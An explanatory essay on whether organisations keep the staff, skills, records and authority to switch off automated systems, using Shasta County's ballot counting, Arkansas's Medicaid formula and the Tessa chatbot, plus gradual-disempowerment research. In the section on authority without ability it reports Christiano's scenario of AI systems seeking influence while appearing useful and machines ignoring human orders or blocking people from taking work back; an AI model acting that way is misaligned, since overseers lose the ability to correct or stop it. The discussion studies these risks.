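# Manual fallback capacity and the switching off of automated systems

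## What has to be in place before an automated system can be switched off

Manual fallback capacity is the people, skills, records, procedures, legal authority and equipment that let an organisation do a task without the automated system that normally does it. It matters most when a government or company withdraws a system, meaning that it decides to stop using it permanently or indefinitely. An outage, when a system fails but is expected back, requires the same capacity for a shorter time. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms in welfare, policing, hiring, education and other fields, and reports that in 24 of them at least one owner had abandoned the algorithm. The cases were chosen for variety and for the amount of public documentation, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often such campaigns succeed.

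Officials can usually stop an automated system immediately, but sometimes nobody has worked out who will do its work afterward. On 24 January 2023 the Board of Supervisors of Shasta County, in northern California, voted to cancel the lease on the machines that counted the county's ballots. The supervisors had no plan for counting the next election, and a month later they voted to explore counting by hand. In March the county's registrar of voters, Darling Allen (2023), estimated in *Voting Systems and Manual Tally in Shasta County* that hand-counting a presidential election would take at least 1,255 temporary staff, about $1.65 million to pay them and a building with room for 1,300 people. Even then, she could not be certain of finishing by the legal deadline.

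### The parts of a fallback

A working fallback needs seven things: people in post, skills they have used recently, records they can reach without the system, a written procedure, legal authority to follow it, equipment, and enough manual throughput (the number of cases people can handle in a given time). An organisation can have six of these and still be unable to do the work manually, because they don't substitute for one another very well.

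The most obvious requirement is people who can take over the work. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the US association closed its helpline in May 2023 in favour of a chatbot named Tessa. The helpline had run for more than 20 years and had nearly 70,000 users in its last full year. Soon after the closure, a user reported that Tessa gave the kind of advice that had led to her own eating disorder, and the association took it down. By then the association had fired the helpline's staff, so what the helpline had learned in two decades was of little use.

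Available people may lack the skill to do the work manually. In August 2023, Shasta's elections office trained about 20 people on practice ballots. Iowa Public Radio (2023) reported that the county had less than half its present population when it last counted an election by hand. Nye County in Nevada had tried a full hand count in 2022. Darling Allen noted that the estimated error rate was 25 percent on the first day, after which the clerk in charge stopped describing the result as official and called the exercise a test.

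The clearest example of the need for records is an outage. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed G-Drive, the storage service where officials kept their working files. According to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, nobody had backed up its 858 terabytes, so the officials still had their posts and training but not their files.

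Written procedures also become outdated, but less noticeably. *AB 969* (2023), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Elections, found that apparently no county in the state had counted a statewide election entirely by hand since 1984. The five counties that did so in the early 1980s each had fewer than 6,000 ballots. After nearly 40 years without such a count, the staff could not tell whether state law still contained suitable processes and safeguards for one.

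In Arkansas the obstacle was legal. In May 2018 a county judge barred the state's Department of Human Services from using a formula that had, since 2016, set how many hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which had brought the case, said nurses could go back to setting the hours at their own discretion. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official replied that his agency had approved only the formula and would not approve professional discretion. According to the department, the older federal permissions that had let nurses decide had expired when the new programme began. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, said the state had asked the federal agency a slanted question and that federal rules did not require an algorithm. He may have been right, but the department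 took the federal answer as binding, and applications piled up.

A manual method may need some of the same equipment as the automated one. Shasta County's November 2022 ballot had 47 versions and 42 contests, and federal and state law require voting equipment that disabled people can use privately and unaided. Darling Allen's hand-count plan therefore assumed that the county would still obtain a certified voting system, partly to produce the ballots.

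The remaining requirement is throughput. Shasta's staff already hand-count a sample of ballots after each election as an audit, so the county had the people, skill and procedure to do it on a small scale. In November 2022 two teams of four spent eight days on 5,535 ballot cards, about 8 percent of the total, and in most precincts they counted no more than five contests. At that rate, hand-counting the 94,084 ballots of November 2020, with 50 contests on each, would take one person roughly 10,900 eight-hour days. Darling Allen's figure, 86,696 hours, is almost the same. California gives a county about a month to finish its count. Adding even a few manual steps to a machine count slows it down. In 2026 a later registrar, Clint Curtis, had staff film the ballots, and Shasta Scout reported the result under the title *ballot filming process is doubling the time needed to count Shasta’s votes*.

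Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on financial firms, counts human staff as protection against an AI failure only if the firm keeps them in post, they can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough. Where a firm has let the manual process lapse, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", regardless of what the firm has recorded in its risk register. The paper's cases are invented illustrations, so it doesn't show how many firms meet this standard. The loss of a fallback can also be hard to notice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which covers only people's ability to catch a given error when the automated checker is down, points out that production can continue while the check is missing.

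### Four ways a withdrawal can end

When an automated system is withdrawn, people may resume the task, but many withdrawals need no manual fallback. Another system, older or newer, may take over, or the organisation may stop the task or cut it back. It may also directly use the human judgements that people had been feeding into the algorithm, instead of the algorithm's output.

Shasta's supervisors ordered a return to manual work, and Legal Aid wanted one in Arkansas, but neither got it. In October 2023 California banned hand counts in all but very small elections. Shasta had meanwhile hired machines for disabled voters from another supplier, Hart InterCivic, and the contract included enough for all voters, Courthouse News reported. The county never used its hand-count process in an election, as Darling Allen confirmed to Shasta Scout in *November Votes Will Be Counted by Machine, Not by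 Hand* (2023). In Arkansas the department held public hearings, readopted the formula with proper notice, and in January 2019 moved to a different method. In both places, after months of argument about manual work, a system ended up doing it. Two cases prove little, but they are a reason not to assume that people will take over when an algorithm is switched off.

When Tessa was withdrawn, its task stopped, at least at first. CBS News noted that the association's statement did not say whether a human helpline would replace the chatbot. Some of the work also stopped after Australia withdrew Robodebt, a scheme that inferred welfare debts from averaged income. Stopping a task requires no fallback, but anyone who relied on the service loses it. That may be nobody, if the task was worthless or harmful, or it may be 70,000 people a year.

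The easiest way to replace an automated system's decisions is to use the human judgements that were fed into it, but few organisations have that option. When the United Kingdom dropped the algorithm that had set A-level grades in 2020, exam boards could reissue results using grades that teachers had already supplied. This works only if people made the judgements before the system was withdrawn and someone kept them. Johnson and colleagues found that such mass reissuing was rare, and that most owners who abandoned a deployed algorithm left its past decisions in place.

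Shelby's classes of AI dependency partly match these outcomes. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm can switch to another model or supplier, "degradable" if it can fall back on a reduced service run by staff or by simple fixed rules, and "irreducible" if the service stops when the AI does. The degradable class includes both staff and fixed rules, although only the first needs trained people, and no class corresponds to the A-level exit. The scheme does show how a dependency can change class while the AI stays the same. A firm with an AI assistant and a fully staffed call centre can cope with losing the assistant. If managers then cut call centre staff because the assistant works well, at some point the firm will no longer be able to cope without it, even though no one decided that this should happen.

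An algorithm is also harder to switch off when other work depends on it. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms inside bureaucratic procedures, where removal has what they call a domino effect. They describe officials scrambling to train human assessors after courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for benefits.

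### Three claims about fallback

People tend to conflate three claims about manual fallback, which need different evidence: that it is necessary for withdrawing an automated system, that it makes withdrawal cheaper, and that it makes decision-makers willing to withdraw the system.

A manual fallback is not always necessary. The eating disorders association took Tessa down without one, and the Arkansas judge stopped a formula for which the state had no approved replacement. A fallback is necessary when the task has to continue, no other system can take it over, and no usable human judgements have been stored. Elections come close to meeting those conditions. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 969* (2023) responded to Shasta by making any cancellation of a voting system provisional until the county has a transition plan and a signed contract for another certified system. Human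 counters don't qualify as a replacement where more than 1,000 registered voters are eligible (5,000 if the election falls outside the regular dates), but the same law allows a hand count when a natural disaster or other emergency rules out the machines. A large county may therefore have to count by hand in an emergency, even though it can otherwise practise only through audits and trial runs.

Few people would dispute that having a fallback makes an automated system cheaper to withdraw, though maintaining the fallback also costs money. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to budget for back-up plans. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends documenting that someone has checked which business processes use a function that can be shut down, and has prepared measures to compensate. Neither source measures how much this preparation would save.

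Officials who lack a fallback differ in their willingness to switch a system off. Shasta's supervisors cancelled their voting machines without one, and their chair, Patrick Jones, still favoured a hand count after the state had outlawed it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shasta County ditched its Dominion voting machines* (2023). The Arkansas department cited its lack of a fallback as the reason to keep its formula. It argued that the judge's order left it unable to assess anyone, and that this was an emergency that allowed it to restore the formula without public notice. The judge held it in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding in 2019 by five votes to two, and that Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, objecting that the department had not shown it had even asked federal officials about another method. An agency that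 likes its algorithm has little reason to look for a replacement, and outsiders can't tell from this record whether the lack of a fallback caused the department's reluctance or was an excuse for it.

### The backlog arithmetic

The cost of a gap is easiest to see as a backlog, the cases that have arrived and that nobody has dealt with. Let *a* be the number of cases arriving each day, *m* the manual throughput per day just after the withdrawal, and *T* the number of days needed to rebuild. The pile grows by *a − m* a day, so when rebuilding ends it stands at

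(*a − m*)*T*.

Call the rebuilt throughput *c*. If *c* is larger than *a*, staff can deal with each day's arrivals and take a further *c − a* cases off the pile, which clears in

(*a − m*)*T* / (*c − a*) days.

Suppose an agency switches off its automated system when it receives 1,000 cases a day, can process 200 by hand, and needs 90 days to hire and train more staff. It falls behind by 800 cases a day and has a backlog of 72,000 after 90 days. If it can then process 1,100 a day, it needs another 720 days to clear the backlog, finishing more than two years after the switch-off.

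The backlog takes that long to clear mainly because the rebuilt throughput is only slightly higher than the number of new cases arriving each day. With a rebuilt throughput of 1,200 cases a day, the clearing time halves to 360 days. With 1,000, which is all the agency needs in ordinary times, the backlog never shrinks. Starting with 600 cases a day by hand instead of 200 halves the backlog, and so does rebuilding in 45 days.

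If staff take cases strictly in order of arrival, no applicant waits close to two years. The longest wait is 72 days, for someone who applies on day 18, because staff working at 200 cases a day take until day 90 to get through the first 18 days' arrivals. After that, waits slowly shorten.

The formula assumes that no finished case has to be redone. If 5 percent of manual decisions are wrong and come back, the rebuilt staff finish 1,045 cases a day, the backlog shrinks by 45 a day instead of 100, and clearing it takes about 1,620 days. At 10 percent, they finish 990 a day and never catch up. Judging by Nye County's first day, newly trained people doing an unfamiliar task could plausibly make errors that often.

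Urgency is missing too. An election count that finishes after the certification deadline has failed, and counting faster the following month does not fix that. A disabled person who needs help with bathing and dressing can't wait for it until an assessor is free.

Demand can also fall while the system is off. Arkansas had 870 unprocessed applications on 11 June 2018, four weeks after the ruling, and almost 2,400 on 8 October, when the judge allowed the formula back into use. If the backlog started from zero on the day of the ruling, it grew by about 31 applications a day at first and about 13 a day afterwards, whereas constant arrivals would have produced steady growth. Some of the 870 may already have been waiting before the ruling, or people may have stopped applying or dropped out. The department's list of reasons why someone might not be assessed includes that the client had died, could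 not be found, had asked to close the case, or no longer qualified financially. Each of these shortens the queue just as a finished assessment would.

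## The argument that switching off depends on capacity automation removes

Officials who can switch off an automated system today may later find that they still have the right to do so but can't cope with the result. No single author makes the whole case for this, but its strongest version has four steps:

1. When organisations withdrew automated systems in the past, this left a gap, and people and methods that had survived automation filled it.
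2. Delegation, in which an organisation hands a task to an automated system so that people no longer routinely do it, removes those people and methods.
3. Rebuilding them takes longer than anyone can bear the disruption.
4. An organisation can therefore keep its formal authority to switch a system off and lose the practical ability to do so.

The conclusion follows only if the task has to continue and no other system can take it over. In Shasta County and Arkansas, another system did take over. People who hold this view can reasonably reply that replacing one AI system with another changes the supplier but leaves people just as dependent on AI. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about taking work back from AI altogether than as one about withdrawing a particular system.

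### Whether surviving skills explain past withdrawals

The idea that automated systems rely for a while on skills people learned before automation goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plant operators. At the time, former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later generations of operators to have.

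If she was right, the first years after automation are a poor guide to how easily people can take the work back later. Arkansas's formula was two years old when Legal Aid proposed returning to nurses' judgement, whereas California's counties had apparently gone almost 40 years without hand-counting a statewide election.

However, neither place returned to manual work, which is already a problem for the claim that surviving people filled the gap. The claim would be wrong if most withdrawals, in a sample not chosen for its outcomes, ended with another system taking over, the task stopping, or officials using judgements they already held. In that case, losing trained staff would not remove what made those withdrawals possible.

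### How delegation removes people and methods

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails. The operators then get little practice at the work the machine does. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, she argued, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced. Operators who have lost skill this way also need more of it than normal, because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong.

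Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process, which is why manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

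She was writing about emergencies, whereas managers who withdraw a system can usually choose the date. Much of her argument depends on time pressure, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers without it. She also treated a process that is simple and cheap to shut down as the easy case. Her hard cases were closer to an aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to stabilise. A benefits office that loses its eligibility software is somewhere in between, because nobody has to react within seconds but closing the office would be hard on claimants. Her point about generations applies best to withdrawals, because advance notice is of limited use if nobody on the staff ever learned the work.

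Bainbridge did not think this loss was inevitable. She suggested giving operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators switched the process to manual.

A fallback can also shrink before any machine takes over the task. When firms and workers expect AI to do a task eventually, they have less reason to develop the human skills for it, which makes them more likely to need the AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. The fallback can shrink even while the existing staff keep their skills, if nobody is training to replace them.

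*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from fields including healthcare, journalism and defence. It lists "capability erosion" as one of six recurring risks, and links deskilling (losing the ability to do a task because a machine does it) to a reduced ability to step in when systems fail. The review includes no original measurements of skill loss, so it doesn't show how quickly it happens.

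Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) deals more directly with withdrawal. He uses "debris" to mean what remains in an organisation after it has removed an AI system. One of his six types, "capability debris", is the loss of human judgement and expertise that results from adopting AI. He argues that organisations often expect these to return once the system is gone, but may instead find that they are short of skilled staff, that unwritten knowledge has disappeared and that people have lost confidence in their own decisions. He distinguishes this from "procedural debris", workflows that still follow the removed system's categories, though an office could easily have both problems.

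Frimpong's evidence for capability debris is thin, as he partly acknowledges. One of his two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon dropped the tool, but nobody has published an independently verified account of how it affected the company's later hiring, so Frimpong calls any claim of lasting influence an inference from mechanisms, not documented evidence. Amazon's recruiters also seem unlikely to have lost skills, since they reportedly consulted the tool's recommendations without relying on them alone.

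His other case is an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to flag possible childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry documented the case, but Frimpong uses it to illustrate harm to families, lost trust and unresolved responsibility, not to show that officials had forgotten how to assess a claim.

Direct tests of manual work would be more useful than either case. The claim that delegation removes the fallback would be wrong if organisations that had delegated a task for years could still do it by hand at close to their old speed and accuracy. The tests would have to include staff who joined after the automation, because testing only veterans would miss the loss that worried Bainbridge.

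### Whether rebuilding takes too long

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. By the time its harmful consequences are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). As *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains, a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic processes. These steps also make the technology harder to change.

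Collingridge called this hardening "entrenchment". Other technologies come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing them too. According to Genus and Stirling, he also blamed competition, which narrows the options people consider, and experts who defend a technology they are attached to. Scale was another obstacle, because projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

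His dilemma applies well to manual fallback. Just after an organisation automates a task, the old staff and procedures are still there and relatively easy to keep, but nobody knows whether the new system will have to be switched off. By the time its faults are clear, the staff may have left. However, Collingridge was writing about correcting decisions on technology in general, and "costly and slow" is a weaker claim than "impossible". He defined control cost as the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and he thought people could keep it down by keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and proceeding in small steps.

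The backlog arithmetic gives a way to state when rebuilding is too slow. If *B* is the largest backlog that people will put up with, and *a* and *m* are again daily arrivals and manual throughput, the organisation has to finish rebuilding within

*B* / (*a − m*) days.

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and *B* is 30,000. An office whose remaining staff can process 800 cases a day by hand has 150 days to rebuild. At 200 a day it has about 38 days, and with no manual capacity it has 30. Most of the margin therefore disappears while the office still has a fair number of people who can do the work. Cutting those people may also slow rebuilding, because fewer remain to train newcomers.

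*B* depends on the task. It is close to zero for tasks like flying an aircraft, and might be very large for an agency checking old tax returns. Canada's Phoenix payroll system, whose fallback the government removed first, had little room for delay because employees expect to be paid on time.

It would be strong evidence against the claim that rebuilding takes too long if several organisations that had lost nearly all their manual capacity for an important task withdrew the system anyway and restored the service before the delay did intolerable harm. Slow rebuilding would prove less than it might seem to, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, a failure to recover over some finite period doesn't establish that recovery is permanently out of reach.

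### Authority without the ability to use it

Sienicki and Sienicki state the argument's conclusion most plainly in the same paper, from October 2026. They write that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly difficult to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They are concerned with whether people can reverse a delegation in practice. They add that this difficulty is "not inevitable", since independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures can make interruption easier.

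Fallback capacity is also only one of six factors in the paper's account of whether people can intervene. For example, someone has to notice the problem and be able to isolate the components responsible. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't weight these factors or estimate how likely the outcome is.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines AI systems pursuing targets that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes. People correct the resulting distortions for a while, but eventually this becomes too hard for human reasoning, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Some systems may also seek influence, and behave usefully while this helps them gain it. He wrote that eventually "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure",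 in which many systems fail together. He thought that avoiding this would probably take a deliberate, large-scale effort to reduce dependence, which might be very expensive.

Christiano also describes a quieter version in which leaders keep their nominal authority, but military commanders issue an order and find it ignored. The commanders could have plenty of capable soldiers and still face machines that don't obey, so missing skills aren't the main problem. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he discussed a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees" and distinguished two difficulties. People would have no other options, and the system could stop them from taking the work back. Fallback capacity would give them an option but do little about the resistance.

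Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour, taxes and cooperation. A government that needs productive taxpayers has a reason to educate them, and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to one that is funded by oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. People in such a state might still vote and hold formal sovereignty while having little influence over its decisions. If so, a well-staffed fallback would let the government take work back from AI but give it little reason to do so.

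Authority may not outlast ability for long. Carl Shulman, replying under Christiano's post (2019), thought such intermediate situations were unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI (which mostly does what they intend) would use it to make better-aligned AI and reverse much of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would lose nearly all control. Christiano had already accepted in the same exchange that the stage he described might look brief to an onlooker. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In Shulman's hopeful case, people wouldn't have to recover their old skills, because AI would do much of the repair work, but they would have to trust that AI.

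The conclusion would be wrong if governments could switch off an AI that did an essential task, and keep it off, even with no staff able to do the task and no other system ready. Arkansas was only a partial test because the judge allowed the formula back within five months.

### Why the record of withdrawals may mislead

Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly describe a sudden takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control gradually. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as a shared assumption of these scenarios. The argument about fallback capacity doesn't require that assumption, because a system that never improves can still outlast the people who knew how to do its work.

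Governments and companies have repeatedly withdrawn automated systems that turned out badly. This is a natural objection to the gradual scenarios, because it suggests that people remain in control. If the argument about fallback is right, however, the record shows control only under conditions that may not last. The withdrawals succeeded while staff, files and older methods still existed, and more successes of the same kind would not show what happens once those resources are gone. The record could even be falsely reassuring. Christiano warned that if people deal well with small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to alert them to the larger risk.

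This argument doesn't make a record of successful withdrawals evidence that people are losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Withdrawals are most informative when the organisation had little or no fallback. If these fail or drag on while the others succeed, they support the argument even if the overall success rate is high. If they go about as well as the others, critics of the gradual scenarios can reasonably treat the record as evidence that people will keep control.

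## The arguments that capacity can be rebuilt, replaced or kept on purpose

Someone can accept that automation wears down human capacity and still doubt that this will make AI impossible to switch off. One reason is that losing capacity may only make it more expensive to withdraw a system. An organisation can hire and train people, buy a different system or give up the task, and it will have time to do so if AI spreads slowly. Another reason is that organisations keep a fallback when somebody makes them pay for it, so losing one is a budget decision they could make differently. I will call these the rebuilding view and the upkeep view, and I will call the argument they oppose the dependence argument.

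### Lost capacity as a cost

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case that there will be time to correct mistakes. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect it to transform the economy over decades.

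Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and sometimes laws have to change around it. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what a person will do in order to make a decision about them, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for the delay in adopting new methods. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

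Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay in less dangerous work. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, but the argument depends more on the stages of adoption than on the numbers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that "deployment is not diffusion". By this they mean that a company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people won't reorganise their work around it that fast.

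If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, organisations will see many of AI's faults while people still do most of the work. Adoption will also be uneven, so an agency that has lost its trained staff may be able to hire from one that hasn't. They don't make this second point, but I think the argument that capacity can be rebuilt depends on it.

They also expect human work to consist increasingly of specifying tasks for AI and overseeing it. For oversight, they prefer audits, monitoring, actions that people can reverse, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a preset limit. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they think people would end up rubber-stamping decisions or losing to a less careful competitor. They think market forces will bring most of this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many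 errors to be good business, but they also want regulation.

People who think capacity can be rebuilt mainly deny that rebuilding takes longer than anyone can bear. They also deny that the task always has to continue and that nothing else can take it over. The forecast about oversight jobs challenges another premise, that delegation removes the people who know the work. I find that challenge weak, because overseeing a task is different from doing it. Bainbridge's plant operators lost their skill because they spent their shifts overseeing. A fail-safe has a similar limit. It can stop a benefits system from making bad decisions, but somebody still has to make good decisions in its place.

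The historical evidence also supports the rebuilding view less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the economic historian Paul David's account of how factories adopted electric power. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, the gains hardly showed up in productivity statistics. They came once owners had redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. This shows that organisations can learn a very different way of working, but not that they can recover one they have lost. Evidence for that would have to come from cases in which an organisation gave up a skill, lost the people who had it and later got it back.

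Some of the reasons organisations are slow to adopt AI would also slow the recovery of manual capacity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows is tacit, or unwritten, which makes it hard for AI to learn. It would be just as hard for new staff to learn once the people who knew it had left. They also cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. An institution that takes decades to modernise may also be slow to rebuild its manual capacity.

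Even when automation spreads slowly across an economy, a particular office can lose its manual capacity quickly. The eating disorders association closed its helpline and dismissed the staff within weeks.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later reply to the writer Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy. They treat misuse separately, because an attacker can do harm with AI without reorganising a company first. For misuse they rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They say that resilience against cyberattacks takes investment and planning, and that the US government's efforts so far have been underwhelming. If manual fallback is similar, many organisations won't use the time that slow adoption gives them.

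### Whether another AI system counts as a replacement

The best reply to the rebuilding view is that a new AI system does not restore the option of doing without AI.

How much replacement helps depends on what was wrong with the first system. Switching models fixes a fault peculiar to one model, but the replacement may fail too if the models share a supplier or a weakness. Shelby describes a financial firm that uses a single AI supplier for its customer assistant, several internal tools and the software that reads new customers' documents. None of these uses may be critical alone, but all of them would fail together. Many firms rely on the same few suppliers, and no single firm can see the full extent of this shared dependency. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related worry about everyone running the same software, and cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They favour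 competition and openly released models partly for this reason. Replacement therefore works best where somebody has made sure that the alternatives are independent of each other.

A defender of replacement can answer that people don't need to be able to do without AI. A hospital prepares for a power cut by keeping a generator, which is another source of electricity, rather than by keeping the ability to run without electricity, and nobody thinks it has lost control of its wards as a result.

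I think this is a good answer when the danger is that the supply will fail. It doesn't help when people have decided that AI shouldn't do the task at all. If a court has ruled that a person must make the decision, for example, a second AI system would break the ruling too. The generator comparison doesn't show that people could still stop using AI in such cases.

### Making someone pay for the fallback

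Supporters of the upkeep view accept much more of the dependence argument. They agree that delegation removes people and methods if nobody intervenes, and that rebuilding from nothing may be too slow, but they deny that the loss is inevitable.

Shelby's AI Resilience Framework applies this to financial firms. UK regulators already require these firms to identify their important services, set an "impact tolerance" for each (the most disruption that is tolerable), and show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible emergency. Shelby complains that firms check whether their AI is fair, accurate and well documented, but often don't ask whether the service would continue without it. Different departments tend to handle the two questions, and those departments rarely share a register.

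The framework has five steps. The firm lists every AI component that each important service relies on, then sorts the components by how critical they are and how easily it could manage without them. Sorting uses the classes described earlier (substitutable, degradable and irreducible) and produces four tiers. The firm then sets limits on how badly each component may perform, arranges and tests a fallback, and finally checks how much depends on any one supplier.

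| Tier | Kind of dependency | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical, with no viable fallback | Tell the board, get assurances from the supplier, plan an exit and try to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | Critical, but another model, staff or fixed rules could take over | Decide how far the service may deteriorate without the AI, and rehearse the switch regularly |
| 3 | Not critical, with no viable fallback | Contain it, and make sure it doesn't creep into critical services |
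| 4 | Not critical, and easily substituted | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

The fallback step applies to everything above Tier 4. Its central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A critical dependency that the register put in Tier 2 belongs in Tier 1 if a test shows the staff can't do the work. Where no fallback is possible, Shelby recommends planning an exit and building the software so that the firm can change models without rewriting everything around them.

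One of Shelby's examples shows that a fallback can be a set of rules rather than a large staff. A firm replaces the fixed rules it used to monitor payments with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 1 if the firm scraps the rules, but if the firm keeps them and somebody maintains them, it can go back to using them. This is probably much cheaper than keeping a full team of human reviewers, though the rules will go out of date if nobody updates them.

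The limits on performance matter because AI can fail without stopping. Shelby describes a model that assesses credit applications while the firm gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model still answers every application on time but gets more and more of them wrong. A firm that measures only downtime won't notice, so firms have to decide in advance how much error counts as failure. This kind of failure also makes fallback harder than the backlog arithmetic suggested, because staff who take over may have to redo months of bad decisions as well as handle the day's new cases.

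Tier 2 doesn't show whether a firm could do without AI, because it groups firms that could switch to a rival model with firms whose staff could do the work themselves. Every firm in an industry could be in Tier 2, with rehearsed plans for changing supplier, and the industry might still have nobody who could do the job without AI. Shelby acknowledges other limits, including that the tiers are qualitative and that a single firm can't assess dependencies that run through the whole sector. Shelby leaves a score for the time and effort needed to replace each component to future work.

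### A statement of what people will stop learning

Shelby's method starts from services that already depend on AI. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) proposes that, before delegating work to AI, an institution ask what people will stop learning if the system succeeds. Yao assumes for the sake of argument that the AI does every task perfectly, so the case for keeping human capacity doesn't depend on the AI's mistakes.

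Yao warns of "capacity dissolution", in which essays, reports and decisions keep coming but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair them. Yao distinguishes this from deskilling because it can happen even when specialists keep their skills, if everyone else has lost the judgement needed to make a challenge effective. The loss accumulates, since each successful delegation can remove another chance to practise. Of the five capacities Yao lists as worth protecting, the closest to manual fallback is "refusal/revision", the ability to refuse automation, leave the automated process and rebuild the old practice or a better one. On Yao's account, an opt-out isn't real if it brings delay or worse service.

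Yao's practical proposal is a "capacity impact statement" with five entries. The paper illustrates it with a university research essay that students may write with AI's help:

1. The practice that is changing, and who is responsible for it. AI can now search for sources, summarise them and draft the essay that a student submits to an instructor.
2. The capacity that the old practice developed or demonstrated. Here it is the ability to judge a source's authority, relevance and limitations.
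3. The people who need that capacity or rely on someone certifying it. Students need the judgement, and instructors need credible evidence of it before they certify a student.
4. How the new process keeps a chance to use the capacity, and what evidence shows that the chance is real. Students might briefly justify their main sources, compare an AI-generated claim with the original source and answer an objection they haven't seen before.
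5. An observable sign that the arrangement needs review or repair. One would be that the essays improve while students repeatedly fail to defend their sources.

If that sign appears, the institution should change the assignment or bring back guided practice. Yao suggests adding the statement to existing reviews, such as those for buying software or approving a course, and making it more detailed when the stakes are high or the change is hard to reverse.

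Yao accepts that this could protect old routines for their own sake, and says that many inherited practices excluded people or wasted their time. Losing a routine is a pressing concern only when the system affects something important, people treat its output as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or have the practice changed. Otherwise, people can stop learning the routine without much loss.

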